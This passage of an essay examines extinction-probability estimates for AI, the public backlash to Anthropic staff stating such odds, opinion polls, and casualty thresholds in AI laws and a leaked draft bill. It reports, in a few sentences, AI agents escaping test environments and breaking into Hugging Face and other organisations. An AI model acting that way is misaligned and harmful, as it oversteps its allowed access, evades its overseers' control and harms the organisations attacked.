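If critics persuaded everyone to give up numbers, people would go back to saying that extinction is "unlikely" or "a real possibility". Such words can suggest very different odds to different people, as the CIA learned in 1951. An official estimate that year called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". When a State Department official asked what this meant, Sherman Kent, one of the analysts responsible, said he put the odds at about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. The official was startled, because he had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

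In "Words of Estimative Probability" (1964), Kent proposed that "probable" should mean about 75%, give or take 12 points, and "almost certain" about 93%, give or take 6. Many analysts, whom Kent called "poets", resisted. They thought that writing on such uncertain matters could convey only a general sense of the odds, which is still the main objection to p(doom). But the Yugoslav estimate hadn't conveyed even that, since readers couldn't tell whether it meant an attack was likely. Words are even worse for small probabilities, because "very unlikely" could describe both the median superforecaster's 0.38% and the one in five million that Thorstad gave Carlsmith.

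Numbers can also carry information that words lose. Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues tested this in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2018), using 888,328 forecasts from a tournament on world politics. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a broad category, such as one of the seven verbal grades that American intelligence analysts use, and checked the rounded forecasts against what had happened. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, and this wasn't just because of extreme forecasts or questions that were settled quickly.

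This is strong evidence that some people can make fine distinctions about politics, but it doesn't show that anyone can make them about extinction. The forecasters in that tournament answered questions whose outcomes later became known, many of them about familiar kinds of events such as elections, and could learn from their mistakes. There is no evidence that a forecast of 14.4% for AI extinction is any better than "somewhere between 1% and 50%".

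Liron Shapira, who hosts the online show *Doom Debates* and asks every guest for a p(doom), defends the question but agrees that arguing over whether the right answer is 30% or 70% would waste time. He says that over a third of his guests answer below 10% or above 90%, or object to giving a number at all. Learning whether a guest is in this group gives about one bit of information, as much as the answer to a yes-or-no question. In one debate, the physicist Max Tegmark put the chance above 90% and the policy analyst Dean Ball put it below 0.1%, and Shapira thinks this gap explained most of their disagreement about policy.

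Shapira's defence is the most convincing because it is so modest, but it doesn't justify most uses of these numbers. One bit of information is enough to tell an audience that Tegmark and Ball disagree about the danger itself. Expected-value calculations that compare AI safety with bednets require far more precision, because a factor of ten can change the answer.

### A die with three hidden sides

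In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests replacing the single number with several. He explains the idea with a die. You have seen three of its six sides, one with a star and two blank. How likely is the die to land on a star?

Only one side definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls the *belief*. Two sides definitely have none, so up to four could have one, and the *plausibility* is 4/6. If you assume that the hidden sides are like the visible ones, a third of which have stars, the *probability* is 1/3. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 measures how much you don't know. If you turned the die over and saw the hidden sides, all three figures would be equal.

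For AI, Lohn divides an expert's view into the weight of evidence for catastrophe, the weight against it, and ignorance, which together add up to one. The belief is the first of these, and the plausibility is whatever remains after subtracting the second. He calculates the probability by leaving ignorance out and dividing the evidence for catastrophe by all the evidence on either side. Two experts can then reach the same 25% in completely different ways:

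| | Evidence for | Evidence against | Ignorance | Belief | Plausibility | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert who knows a lot | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Expert who knows very little | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.1% | 99.7% | 25% |

The first expert has all the relevant evidence, so more research would not change the 25%. The second has almost none, so one good experiment might move the figure to 2% or to 80%. A government should ask the second expert for more research before doing anything expensive and irreversible, but it would gain nothing by waiting for more from the first.

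Lohn also shows that people with very different odds may agree about the evidence for catastrophe. In the 2023 follow-up, the sceptics began at 0.1% and the concerned group at 25%. Both could have had a belief of 0.05%, if the sceptics thought there was a lot of evidence against catastrophe and the concerned group thought there was hardly any. In that case, they should have spent their time arguing about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked them the extra questions, so it is impossible to tell.

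One problem with Lohn's formula is that it gives a probability of 100% for an expert with one scrap of evidence for catastrophe, none against and almost complete ignorance. Another common approach is to split the ignorance evenly between the two outcomes. This raises the die's chance of landing on a star from 33% to 42% (5/12), and the second expert's probability from 25% to almost 50%. The probability depends on how one treats ignorance, which is a reason both to report the ignorance separately and to distrust the 25%.

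Combining experts' estimates is harder still, because the same two numbers can produce answers that differ about tenfold. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% confident of catastrophe. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, their combined belief is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32%, because both have evidence for catastrophe and neither has evidence against it. If the remainder represents evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule used to combine them.

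Lohn concedes that these are also attempts to "quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have had less practice with them than with probabilities. He advises policymakers who ask an expert for the probability of an AI catastrophe to also ask how strong the evidence is that it will happen, and how strong the evidence is that it won't. This seems clearly worthwhile, but journalists might report only the plausibility. A headline that gave AI extinction a plausibility of 99.7% would frighten people, although the figure means only that an expert has almost no evidence against it.

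### The reactor safety study

The US government has already had to withdraw a famous estimate of this kind. In 1975 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission published a study of reactor accidents led by Norman Rasmussen, an MIT engineer. His team started with a possible fault, such as a broken pipe, and traced what would happen if each safety system worked or failed. They used records of pumps, valves and switches to estimate how often each system would fail, then multiplied the frequency of the fault by the probabilities of the failures that followed. If a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years and the emergency cooling fails once in 100 attempts, both will happen together about once in 100,000 years.

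The team concluded that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation. They estimated a one-in-a-million chance per year that the 100 reactors then expected in the United States would cause an accident killing 1,000 or more people. The summary compared this with the chance that a meteorite would kill as many, and people remembered the comparison.

Multiplying like this works only if the failures are independent. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks and set fire to the insulation around some cables. The fire disabled many of one reactor's safety systems at once. The team did consider such shared causes of failure, but it is hard to list them all in advance.

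In 1978, a review group led by the physicist Harold Lewis praised the method but found that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its results. The group could not tell whether the estimated probabilities were too high or too low. In January 1979, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the overall risk figure reliable. Two months later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

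Critics of p(doom) could reasonably cite this as a warning. Rasmussen's team had failure records for real pumps and valves, while Carlsmith had only his judgement for each of his six steps. But the Lewis group did not conclude that reactors were safe, or that they were dangerous. An estimate that is in doubt may be too high or too low. Another reader of AI Snake Oil, Aryeh Englander, made the same point to Narayanan and Kapoor, who had argued that restricting AI was unnecessary and might even increase the risk. He asked how they could be so sure if nobody can estimate the risk.

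Engineers also kept the part of Rasmussen's work that had survived the review. Rasmussen had identified small leaks and operators' mistakes as major sources of danger, and both contributed to the accident at Three Mile Island. After the accident, regulators made much more use of his method to find weak points in particular plants, which they could do without trusting the total. Carlsmith's steps could serve a similar purpose. Halving the probability of any one step halves the final risk, whether the total is 5% or 50%, so people who disagree about p(doom) can still work out together which step would be easiest to halve.

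## Public anger at AI developers who state the odds of extinction

When Carlsmith first arrived at his 5% estimate, he was a philosopher studying a danger that other people were creating. Hubinger works for one of the companies creating it, so people hear his figure differently. A volcanologist who gives a 10% chance of an eruption will be asked whether the estimate is right, but a mining company's geologist who gives a 10% chance that the company's digging will cause one will also be asked why the company is still digging.

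### A resignation and a reply

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training an AI model. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives" by racing to build a superintelligence that could improve itself. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes him as writing that AI developers "earnestly believe" their work might wipe out humanity before 2030. He added that senior staff toned this down for the press but told him privately that they were afraid.

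Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within the next decade. He wrote that he believed Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to solve the problem.

Other researchers backed them. *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Samuel Marks, also at Anthropic, said more senior employees were generally more concerned. According to *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026), Paul Christiano, who joined OpenAI's board that week, saw a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI irreversibly "in the very near term". The presenter of the BBC's *Newsnight* responded "Wow. Oh my god." when Geoffrey Hinton called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable".

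*The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reports that by 10 September, Coxon's post had 159 million views and Hubinger's had 41 million. X counts a view whenever a post appears on a screen, so far fewer people will have read them, but the audience was still unusually large. When Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024 with a very similar complaint, his post drew about 6 million views (Fortune, 2026).

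Hubinger's estimate wasn't high for his industry. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, had put the risk as high as 20%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Neither estimate caused nearly as much anger, so the size of Hubinger's number can't explain the reaction. Amodei left listeners to imagine the outcome, while Hubinger described it and admitted that his employer had no plan to prevent it.

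Events had also made the danger more believable. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's models had also escaped their test environments and compromised at least three organisations. Hubinger had been saying much the same for years. In a 2022 talk he guessed that an AI that thinks it can kill us "just murders us", but as Newton points out, AI felt less serious then.

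### Ghoulish, unqualified or insincere?

Some critics found it inhuman to talk like this at all. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport called the researchers' rhetoric "brazen, anti-humanist, and, quite frankly, deranged". His title is unfair, because a threat comes with a demand and Hubinger made none. But Newport was right that it is very strange for employees to describe their company's product in this way and then go back to work. Hubinger made the impression worse by writing that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!", because the exclamation mark sounded almost cheerful. Kahn had offended people by sounding calm, but tone is a poor guide to what either man felt.

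In *The contagion of fear* (2026), published on The Observation Deck, the engineer Bryan Cantrill called such claims "ghoulish" and worked out what they would mean for a family. If Hubinger is right, a baby born today has a more than 10% chance of dying because of AI before starting middle school. That is more than ten times an American newborn's chance of dying from anything else before the age of ten, which is under 1%.

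Cantrill gave the example as a reason for disbelief, but it is also a clear explanation of what Hubinger's 10% means. It works in the same way as the Boston doctors' figure of 1,700 patients for each surviving doctor.

Cantrill also confessed to a prank from his first year at university. He and some friends ran into a computer lab full of humanities students and shouted that a virus was spreading through the machines. The students panicked and pulled out cables, and some lost their work in the week before finals. When the pranksters admitted it was a joke, many refused to believe them. The story shows that people who seem knowledgeable can spread fear quickly and have trouble undoing it. But Cantrill knew there was no virus, whereas Hubinger believes what he said. If the pranksters had thought there was a one in ten chance of a virus, they would have been right to tell the students.

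In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes* (2026), the software engineer Jake Gold objected that most people who hear "10%" from Hubinger, the head of alignment science at Anthropic, will assume it is an expert estimate. He pointed out that epidemiologists who made forecasts during the COVID-19 pandemic at least had earlier outbreaks to compare. He added that Hubinger only graduated in 2019, but this is a weak objection, since Hinton is in his late seventies and just as worried. Gold's point about the job title is much stronger, because there is little evidence that experts of any age can forecast extinction.

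Gold wants AI researchers to warn people without using numbers. Coxon did that, and his post had almost four times as many views as Hubinger's, so a warning doesn't need a number to get attention. But readers couldn't tell what odds Coxon had in mind, just as Sherman Kent's readers couldn't tell what odds "a serious possibility" meant.

In an online discussion of p(doom), one commenter disliked the term because it turns mass death into a joke. The commenter pointed out that nobody would want a catchy name for the probability that a government will send an ethnic group to the gas chambers within three years. But the commenter also gave a good reason to ask for the number, which is that AI safety researchers can be so cheerful in person that visitors take them for optimists. When asked about the risk, they call it "high", as climate scientists do with climate change, and some admit only when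 pressed for a number that they expect the visitor's children to die.

Other people suspected a sales pitch. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*, many saw Hubinger's post, which came weeks before Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public, as either a terrible blunder or deliberate "fear marketing". Warning that a product might end the world can make it sound powerful. Coxon had expected this charge and denied it in his post. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before his shares vested, so he had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's value. Hubinger can't say that, but he was already making such warnings in 2022, before Claude was on sale. He is almost certainly sincere, but his warnings may still help to sell shares, and his sincerity doesn't explain why his employer was willing to let him post.

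Some critics didn't believe the warnings. A senior Pentagon official dismissed them as a "doom loop", according to Constantin. The science writer Philip Ball argued in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* that the AI industry had imposed the story of extinction on everyone else, and that journalists had assumed the people making the technology must know best. He was right about many of the journalists. But he also mentioned Nick Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, who gave similar warnings years ago with no AI product to sell, so the industry can't have invented the story.

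Sharp (2026) wrote more bluntly in *Some of All Fears* that "some people are just crazy". He recalled that in 2019 Amodei and others at OpenAI had thought GPT-2, a much weaker predecessor of ChatGPT, too dangerous to release. He also listed practical obstacles to killing everyone. Bioweapons are difficult to make, launching a nuclear missile requires several people to cooperate, and banks keep offline backups.

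Past false alarms are a fair reason to trust Amodei's warnings less. The practical obstacles are a better objection, because they concern how the deaths would actually happen. But Hubinger was forecasting what AI might do over ten years, and some of these obstacles may be much smaller for later systems. His estimate of just over 10% also doesn't require all of them to fail in most cases, because it still makes survival far more likely than not.

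### A one in ten chance of a crash

Axios explained the anger by imagining Boeing's head of safety telling a passenger before take-off that the next generation of aircraft has a one in ten chance of ending in catastrophe, and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin had used a starker version in The New York Times in 2023, in which half the engineers who built the plane a passenger is boarding give it a 10% chance of crashing.

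Axios' version is more accurate because it places the danger in a future aircraft. Hubinger's 10% figure was for AI over the next decade, and he was worried about superintelligence, not about today's chatbots killing their users.

Axios correctly explains that AI researchers sometimes use a figure like 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. But that uncertainty wouldn't reassure an airline passenger. If Boeing said the risk of a crash might be 1% or 30% and that it had no way to tell, it would still be sensible to get off the plane.

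Aviation regulators expect any single type of failure that would destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. A 10% chance of extinction over ten years is about one in 800,000 per hour, roughly 1,200 times that limit, and it applies to everyone alive rather than to one planeload. People also can't opt out of the risk from superintelligence the way passengers can refuse to board a plane.

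The comparison gives less support to people who were angry with Hubinger for speaking, because passengers would be furious with Boeing for carrying on with the new aircraft, but most would be grateful to its head of safety for telling them. It also leaves out competition. Grounding a Boeing plane doesn't make Airbus planes more likely to crash, but AI developers say that if a careful company in their industry stops, a careless one will take its place.

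### "If you believe it, stop building"

The columnist Parmy Olson thought the warnings from Anthropic were too weak. On 12 September, Amodei published an essay that called on AI companies to slow down their most advanced research. He said in television interviews the next day that he agreed with Coxon. In *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak* (2026), Olson replied that if he truly agreed, he would halt his company's most advanced research, especially on AI that can build its own successors. Many other critics made a similar argument, which has three premises:

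1. The developers believe AI has a more than 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years.
2. It is wrong to add to a danger that large if you can avoid it.
3. A company that builds advanced AI adds to the danger.
4. So the company should stop.

Some people conclude that because the companies haven't stopped developing AI, they can't really believe it might cause extinction. This is a poor inference, because people often keep doing things they believe are dangerous, especially if they are paid well or think stopping would achieve nothing.

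The second premise is hard to reject. A person may accept a one in ten chance of dying for a good enough reason, but the developers are taking that chance with everyone's lives. The developers therefore mostly dispute the third premise. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that researchers keep going because they think a competitor would move faster if they stopped.

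Whether that is a good reason depends on how much Anthropic's participation changes the risk, which Hubinger didn't estimate. If the risk is 10% with Anthropic in the race and would be 12% without it, Anthropic reduces the risk by two percentage points, or 160 million expected deaths, and it would be wrong to stop. But if Anthropic makes its rivals hurry, the risk without it might be only 8%, and the company would be adding 160 million expected deaths by continuing. Hubinger's estimate is compatible with both cases. A company that defends itself in this way should publish its estimate of the difference, or at least explain why it believes its participation lowers the risk.

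There is reason to doubt an AI company's claim that its rivals would be more careless, since every company can say this and it can be true of only one. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they thought their colleagues paid too little attention to safety, and there are now two leading companies in the race instead of one. They may have made the race safer, since OpenAI now has to compete with a company that talks constantly about safety, but they have also brought much more money and talent into it.

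The developers' reply is also an argument only against one company stopping alone. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Amodei wanted the leading American companies to slow down together, and that Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, endorsed the idea. If the heads of three rival companies all want to slow down, none of them can easily use the other two as an excuse for hurrying, though they could still point to companies in China.

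Olson cites a precedent for stopping together. In 1974 leading biologists called for a voluntary halt to certain gene-splicing experiments because they might be hazardous. Other scientists respected the halt, which lasted until a conference the following year, where scientists agreed on safety rules. But few laboratories could do the experiments, and none had promised investors hundreds of billions of dollars. Olson thinks AI investors needn't lose out, since businesses have barely begun to use the AI that already exists, and Anthropic could prosper by helping them install it.

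Newport's demand is narrower. He wants the companies to stop developing agents that have hacking tools and run for days without safeguards or supervision. He thinks this would barely reduce their revenue. If so, competition gives them little reason to refuse. Stopping would deal with incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, but it wouldn't satisfy Hubinger, who worries mainly about superintelligence, which Newport doesn't expect these agents to become.

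The argument also applies differently to different employees. Coxon worked on making models more capable, which he thought added to the danger, and Anthropic lost his help when he resigned. Hubinger works on keeping models under control, and if he left, the company would probably build the same models with less work on controlling them. Hubinger is in a better position than George, the chemist in Bernard Williams's example, who could do good at the weapons laboratory only by working slowly. Coxon may have been right to leave and Hubinger right to stay, even though they agree about the odds.

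Critics accused Kahn of accepting deaths because he asked audiences how many they could bear. Hubinger never suggested that any number of deaths was acceptable, but his critics accuse him of continuing to risk them. Kahn rightly told people who wanted him to keep quiet that refusing to discuss a danger doesn't make it smaller. Hubinger can use the same argument to defend publishing his estimate, but not to defend building the systems it concerns. Still, a company that built the same systems and hid what its staff believed about them would surely be worse.

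### Did the public change its mind?

Several polls asked Americans about AI and extinction in the year around Coxon's resignation. *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (SmarterArticles, 2026) reports the first poll in the table below, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain) the second, *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) the third, and *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026) the last.

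| Date | Pollster | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Yahoo News and YouGov | Somewhat or very likely that AI will destroy humanity | 53% |
| May–June 2026 | The Argument | Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | 27% |
| 13–15 September 2026 | Politico | At least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity | 63% |
| September 2026 | Quinnipiac | Very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival | 73% |

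The wording of the polls matters a great deal, so the difference between 27% and 73% doesn't show that fear rose that much over the summer. The first two polls both took place before the resignation, yet one found twice as many people expecting the worst as the other. Someone who gives extinction a 10% chance might call that a "moderate risk" but would never call extinction "likely". "Concerned" is vaguer still, because a person can think an outcome very improbable and be deeply concerned about it.

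The best comparison comes from Quinnipiac, which asked in both March and September whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. In March, 55% expected more harm, according to Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In September, three weeks after one of the most widely seen warnings in history, 53% did. Because the question was about daily life, people may have become more afraid of extinction without changing their answer.

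YouGov has asked over several years how concerned people are that AI will end the human race. In late 2024, 36% were very or somewhat concerned, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?*. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that between 2023 and 2026 the share rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives, from 45% to 44%. A warning that frightened everyone would have raised concern in both groups. Liberals may also have become more worried well before September.

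Fear doesn't necessarily make people want action. In The Argument's poll, only 6% of voters named AI as one of their two most important issues, and a quarter of all voters thought AI was likely to cause extinction but didn't name it as a top issue. In a September Politico poll, 48% said AI was already good enough and companies should pause. But when Quinnipiac also offered the option of slowing down, 47% chose that, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety.

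The polls also suggest that candour may not earn developers trust. About half of Politico's respondents thought AI leaders believed their own warnings about human extinction, while 26% thought the warnings were marketing. Yet 74% told Quinnipiac that they had little or no trust in those leaders. Many Americans apparently think developers are being honest about the danger but don't trust them to deal with it, which is roughly what one would expect from people who take the warnings seriously.

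For the experimental study *Existential Risk Narratives about AI Do Not Distract from Its Immediate Harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe, but not less worried about immediate harms such as bias. This is good evidence against the claim that talk of extinction distracts people from present problems. But Hoes and Gilardi tested the subject of a headline, so their results can't show whether people respond differently when a warning uses "10%" instead of "could", or when it comes from a developer instead of an outsider.

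### Politicians, companies and courts

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had already announced a bill to ban superintelligence and temporarily pause the development of advanced AI earlier that month, before Coxon resigned. Two days after the resignation, news broke that Senator Josh Hawley was investigating the Hugging Face attack, which gave him reason to investigate even without Hubinger's post. In the same week, the UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, asked countries for "cast-iron guarantees" on AI safety, according to Fortune. After Politico published its poll, Senator Chris Van Hollen called for mandatory safeguards and testing and said "we need to pump the brakes", according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026). President Trump continued to play down the danger.

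The response most clearly connected with the posts came from the industry. Amodei published his essay four days after Coxon resigned. Altman agreed that the companies should slow down and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026.

Someone suing an AI company for endangering the public could also quote warnings like these from its leaders as evidence that the company knew about the danger. The warnings would be much weaker evidence of how large the danger is, because nobody at the companies can produce a calculation behind the odds. The company's lawyers might argue, as Gold does, that the numbers are only guesses. A private plaintiff suing under California's law against unfair business practices would also have to show a loss of money or property, which is difficult for a catastrophe that hasn't happened.

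Even a weak case would be expensive to fight, so executives have a reason to say less in public. Coxon had complained that they were already more guarded with journalists than with colleagues. American companies that sell shares to the public must still tell investors about the main risks, but a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to describe the danger in general terms, without giving odds.

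## Numbers of deaths as legal thresholds

A law has to specify when its duties and powers apply. Legislators who want to regulate the most dangerous AI systems have often used a casualty threshold, a number of deaths or injuries at which a rule takes effect.

People easily take a legal threshold for deaths to mean the number of deaths allowed. Suppose a city must send inspectors to any restaurant where ten customers fall ill. The councillors who chose ten did not necessarily think nine poisonings were acceptable. They may have had few inspectors, or expected doctors and courts to deal with smaller outbreaks. But a diner who hears only the number might well wonder whether anybody cares about the first nine people who fall ill.

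### More than 50 people

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will play a material part in killing or seriously injuring over 50 people, or in destroying or damaging property worth over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident.

The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

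Developers with revenue above $500 million must publish how they assess and reduce risks of this size, and summarise their assessments whenever they release a new model. Every three months, they must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risks from models they use internally. Some duties begin with a single victim, so the threshold of 50 is clearly not a number of deaths the law allows. If a developer loses control of a model and one person dies or suffers any bodily injury, the company must report it within 15 days.

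New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final wording, which the law firm Wiley quotes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), copies California's definition almost exactly, including "the death of, or serious injury to, more than fifty people" and the billion-dollar threshold.

Both states started with a higher number. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at more than 100 people, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The RAISE Act that New York's governor first signed in December 2025 applied to harm to 100 or more people, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It also banned developers from releasing a model that would "create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". In March 2026 New York halved the number but dropped the ban, which had been the strictest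 part of the law. Comparing only the numbers would therefore wrongly suggest that the law had become stricter.

### The leaked bill

On 16 October 2026, five weeks after Hubinger's post, Politico published a confidential draft federal bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026), the main provision would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

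| Rule | People killed or seriously injured | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| RAISE Act, December 2025 | 100 or more | The developer may not release the model if the risk is unreasonable |
| RAISE Act, March 2026 | More than 50 | The developer must publish and report |
| SB 53 | More than 50 | The developer must publish and report |
| Anthropic's draft | More than 50, imminently | The government may ask a court to block the model |

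The number itself appalled many readers. Truthdig's headline, *AI Industry Leader Wants 50 Free Kills* (2026), is typical. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) joked that killing 49 people apparently "isn't really a problem". Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) reported the complaint that technology companies would dictate "acceptable body counts".

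The phrase "free kills" misdescribes the draft, which would let the government act before anyone died, since the number refers to deaths that officials expect. Serious injuries count too, so a model expected to maim 51 people and kill none would qualify. A company that killed fewer people would still face consequences. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, as saying that the threshold came from California law and "does not absolve companies of liability". In *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks*, the adviser Mark Neely (2026) rightly wrote that a threshold for blocking a release "is not a declaration that smaller harms are acceptable".

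The columnist Caitlin Johnstone (2026), in *Anthropic Would Kill 50 Humans To Roll Out The Next AI Model*, also divided $1 billion by 50 and concluded that Anthropic values a human life at $20 million. But the law would treat 51 serious injuries the same as 51 deaths, so the division doesn't give a price for either. If it did, the price would be fairly high, since the US Department of Transportation used $13.7 million per life in 2024 when it decided which safety measures were worth their cost. Still, a sentence with 50 people and a sum of money as alternatives looks very much like a taboo trade-off, so people's disgust is not surprising.

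Legislators can avoid naming a number of deaths, as California's did in SB 1047, a stricter AI bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. The bill specified $500 million in damage but referred to "mass casualties" without saying how many. Leaving the number out was hardly more respectful to the dead, since a judge would have had to pick one later, and until then neither the companies nor the public would have known it.

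Lawmakers could also set the threshold at one. This would be unworkable for AI in general, because more than a billion people use it and any popular model will probably contribute to somebody's serious injury. But Anthropic's draft already excluded nearly all such cases by listing only three causes. If a model is about to help someone release a biological weapon, a court seems to have little reason to ask whether the weapon will kill 30 people or 60. Naming a number isn't callous in itself, but this law may not have needed one.

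### "If" and "only if"

Cimino was right that the figure came from California, where Anthropic had endorsed SB 53 because it would "formalize practices" the company already followed. The number had caused no comparable anger there. The main difference is that SB 53 requires a developer to do certain things *if* a risk exceeds the threshold, while the draft would have let the government block a model *only if* the risk exceeded it.

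In California, the developer of a model likely to kill 40 people could leave that risk out of its published assessments of catastrophic risk, though the state would keep any other powers it had. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could not have blocked the model, and TechSpot reports that no other federal department, agency or office could have suspended it either. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) reports that the draft would also have stopped state legislatures and courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds.

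Cimino said the threshold did not restrict the government's other tools for protecting the public. Some would have remained, including export controls and national security powers, but his claim is hard to reconcile with a clause that removes every other agency's power to suspend a model. Novara Media's headline, *Rogue AI Must Threaten 50 Lives Before Being Shut Down, Anthropic Suggests* (2026), was therefore much closer to the truth than Truthdig's.

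It also mattered who had written the rule. Neely pointed out that companies which draft their own regulations tend to set requirements they can meet. Anthropic had chosen to make the number a minimum for intervention, though it hadn't chosen the number itself. New York's original RAISE Act had also used a casualty threshold, about twice as high, to decide when a model was too dangerous to release. Its loudest opponents were companies and investors who thought it too strict. People probably give an elected legislature more benefit of the doubt than a company, although the comparison is imperfect because that law restrained developers and the draft would have restrained the government.

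Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, thinks complaints that the threshold was too high were just as valid when California adopted it. Legislators had compromised between people who wanted a lower number and an industry that wanted a higher one. But the compromise looked worse by October, after the public had seen AI agents break into Hugging Face.

### A weak bill at any number

Specialists in AI policy were angry about the draft for reasons that had little to do with the figure of 50. They compared it with the FRONTIER Act, which a Republican and a Democrat had introduced in the House of Representatives in July. Both bills would require outside evaluators to examine AI companies. But Shakeel Hashim found that Anthropic's draft set no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least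 bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

Blocking a model would also have been difficult. The Commerce Department would have had to make a detailed case to a federal court, which would decide every question without deferring to the department or the evaluators. The judge would have had to consider how an order might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not require the judge to consider the harm from not blocking the model.

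All of these faults would remain if Congress lowered the threshold from 50 deaths to one. A bill with strict evaluators and the power to block a model quickly could keep the threshold at 50 and still satisfy many of the specialists, though not Johnstone. The two objections call for different remedies, and a company could easily answer the louder one, about the number, by lowering it and changing nothing else.

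The word "imminent" probably excludes more dangers than the number of deaths does. The danger Hubinger described would kill far more than 50 people, but the developer's lawyer could argue that a danger spread over a decade is not imminent, and might well win. SB 53 requires only a "material" risk, so its definition can cover slower dangers.

Cimino compared the proposed power to how the US government handles urgent dangers at work. Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, officials can ask a federal court to stop an activity that could be expected to kill or seriously harm someone before ordinary enforcement could prevent it. The comparison counts against the threshold, because the law sets no minimum number of workers. Mowshowitz adds that the court can issue a temporary order without first notifying the employer. He wants something similar for AI, in which the government blocks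 a model immediately and the company argues afterwards. Anthropic reasonably worries that officials might abuse such a power, but an official acting in bad faith could meet a casualty threshold by predicting 51 deaths, so a fast appeal would protect the company better.

Anthropic soon told lawmakers that its wording on which state laws the bill would override was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Cimino said it was "probably time to re-evaluate thresholds", but did not propose a replacement for the number that had caused most of the headlines.

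### How many deaths would deter the Soviet Union?

Governments used casualty thresholds long before anyone wrote laws about AI. US Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara used a criterion he called "assured destruction" to decide how many nuclear weapons the United States needed. In early 1968 he told Congress that the country should be able to absorb a surprise attack and still kill a fifth to a quarter of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry. The Soviet population was about 240 million, so this meant 48 to 60 million deaths.

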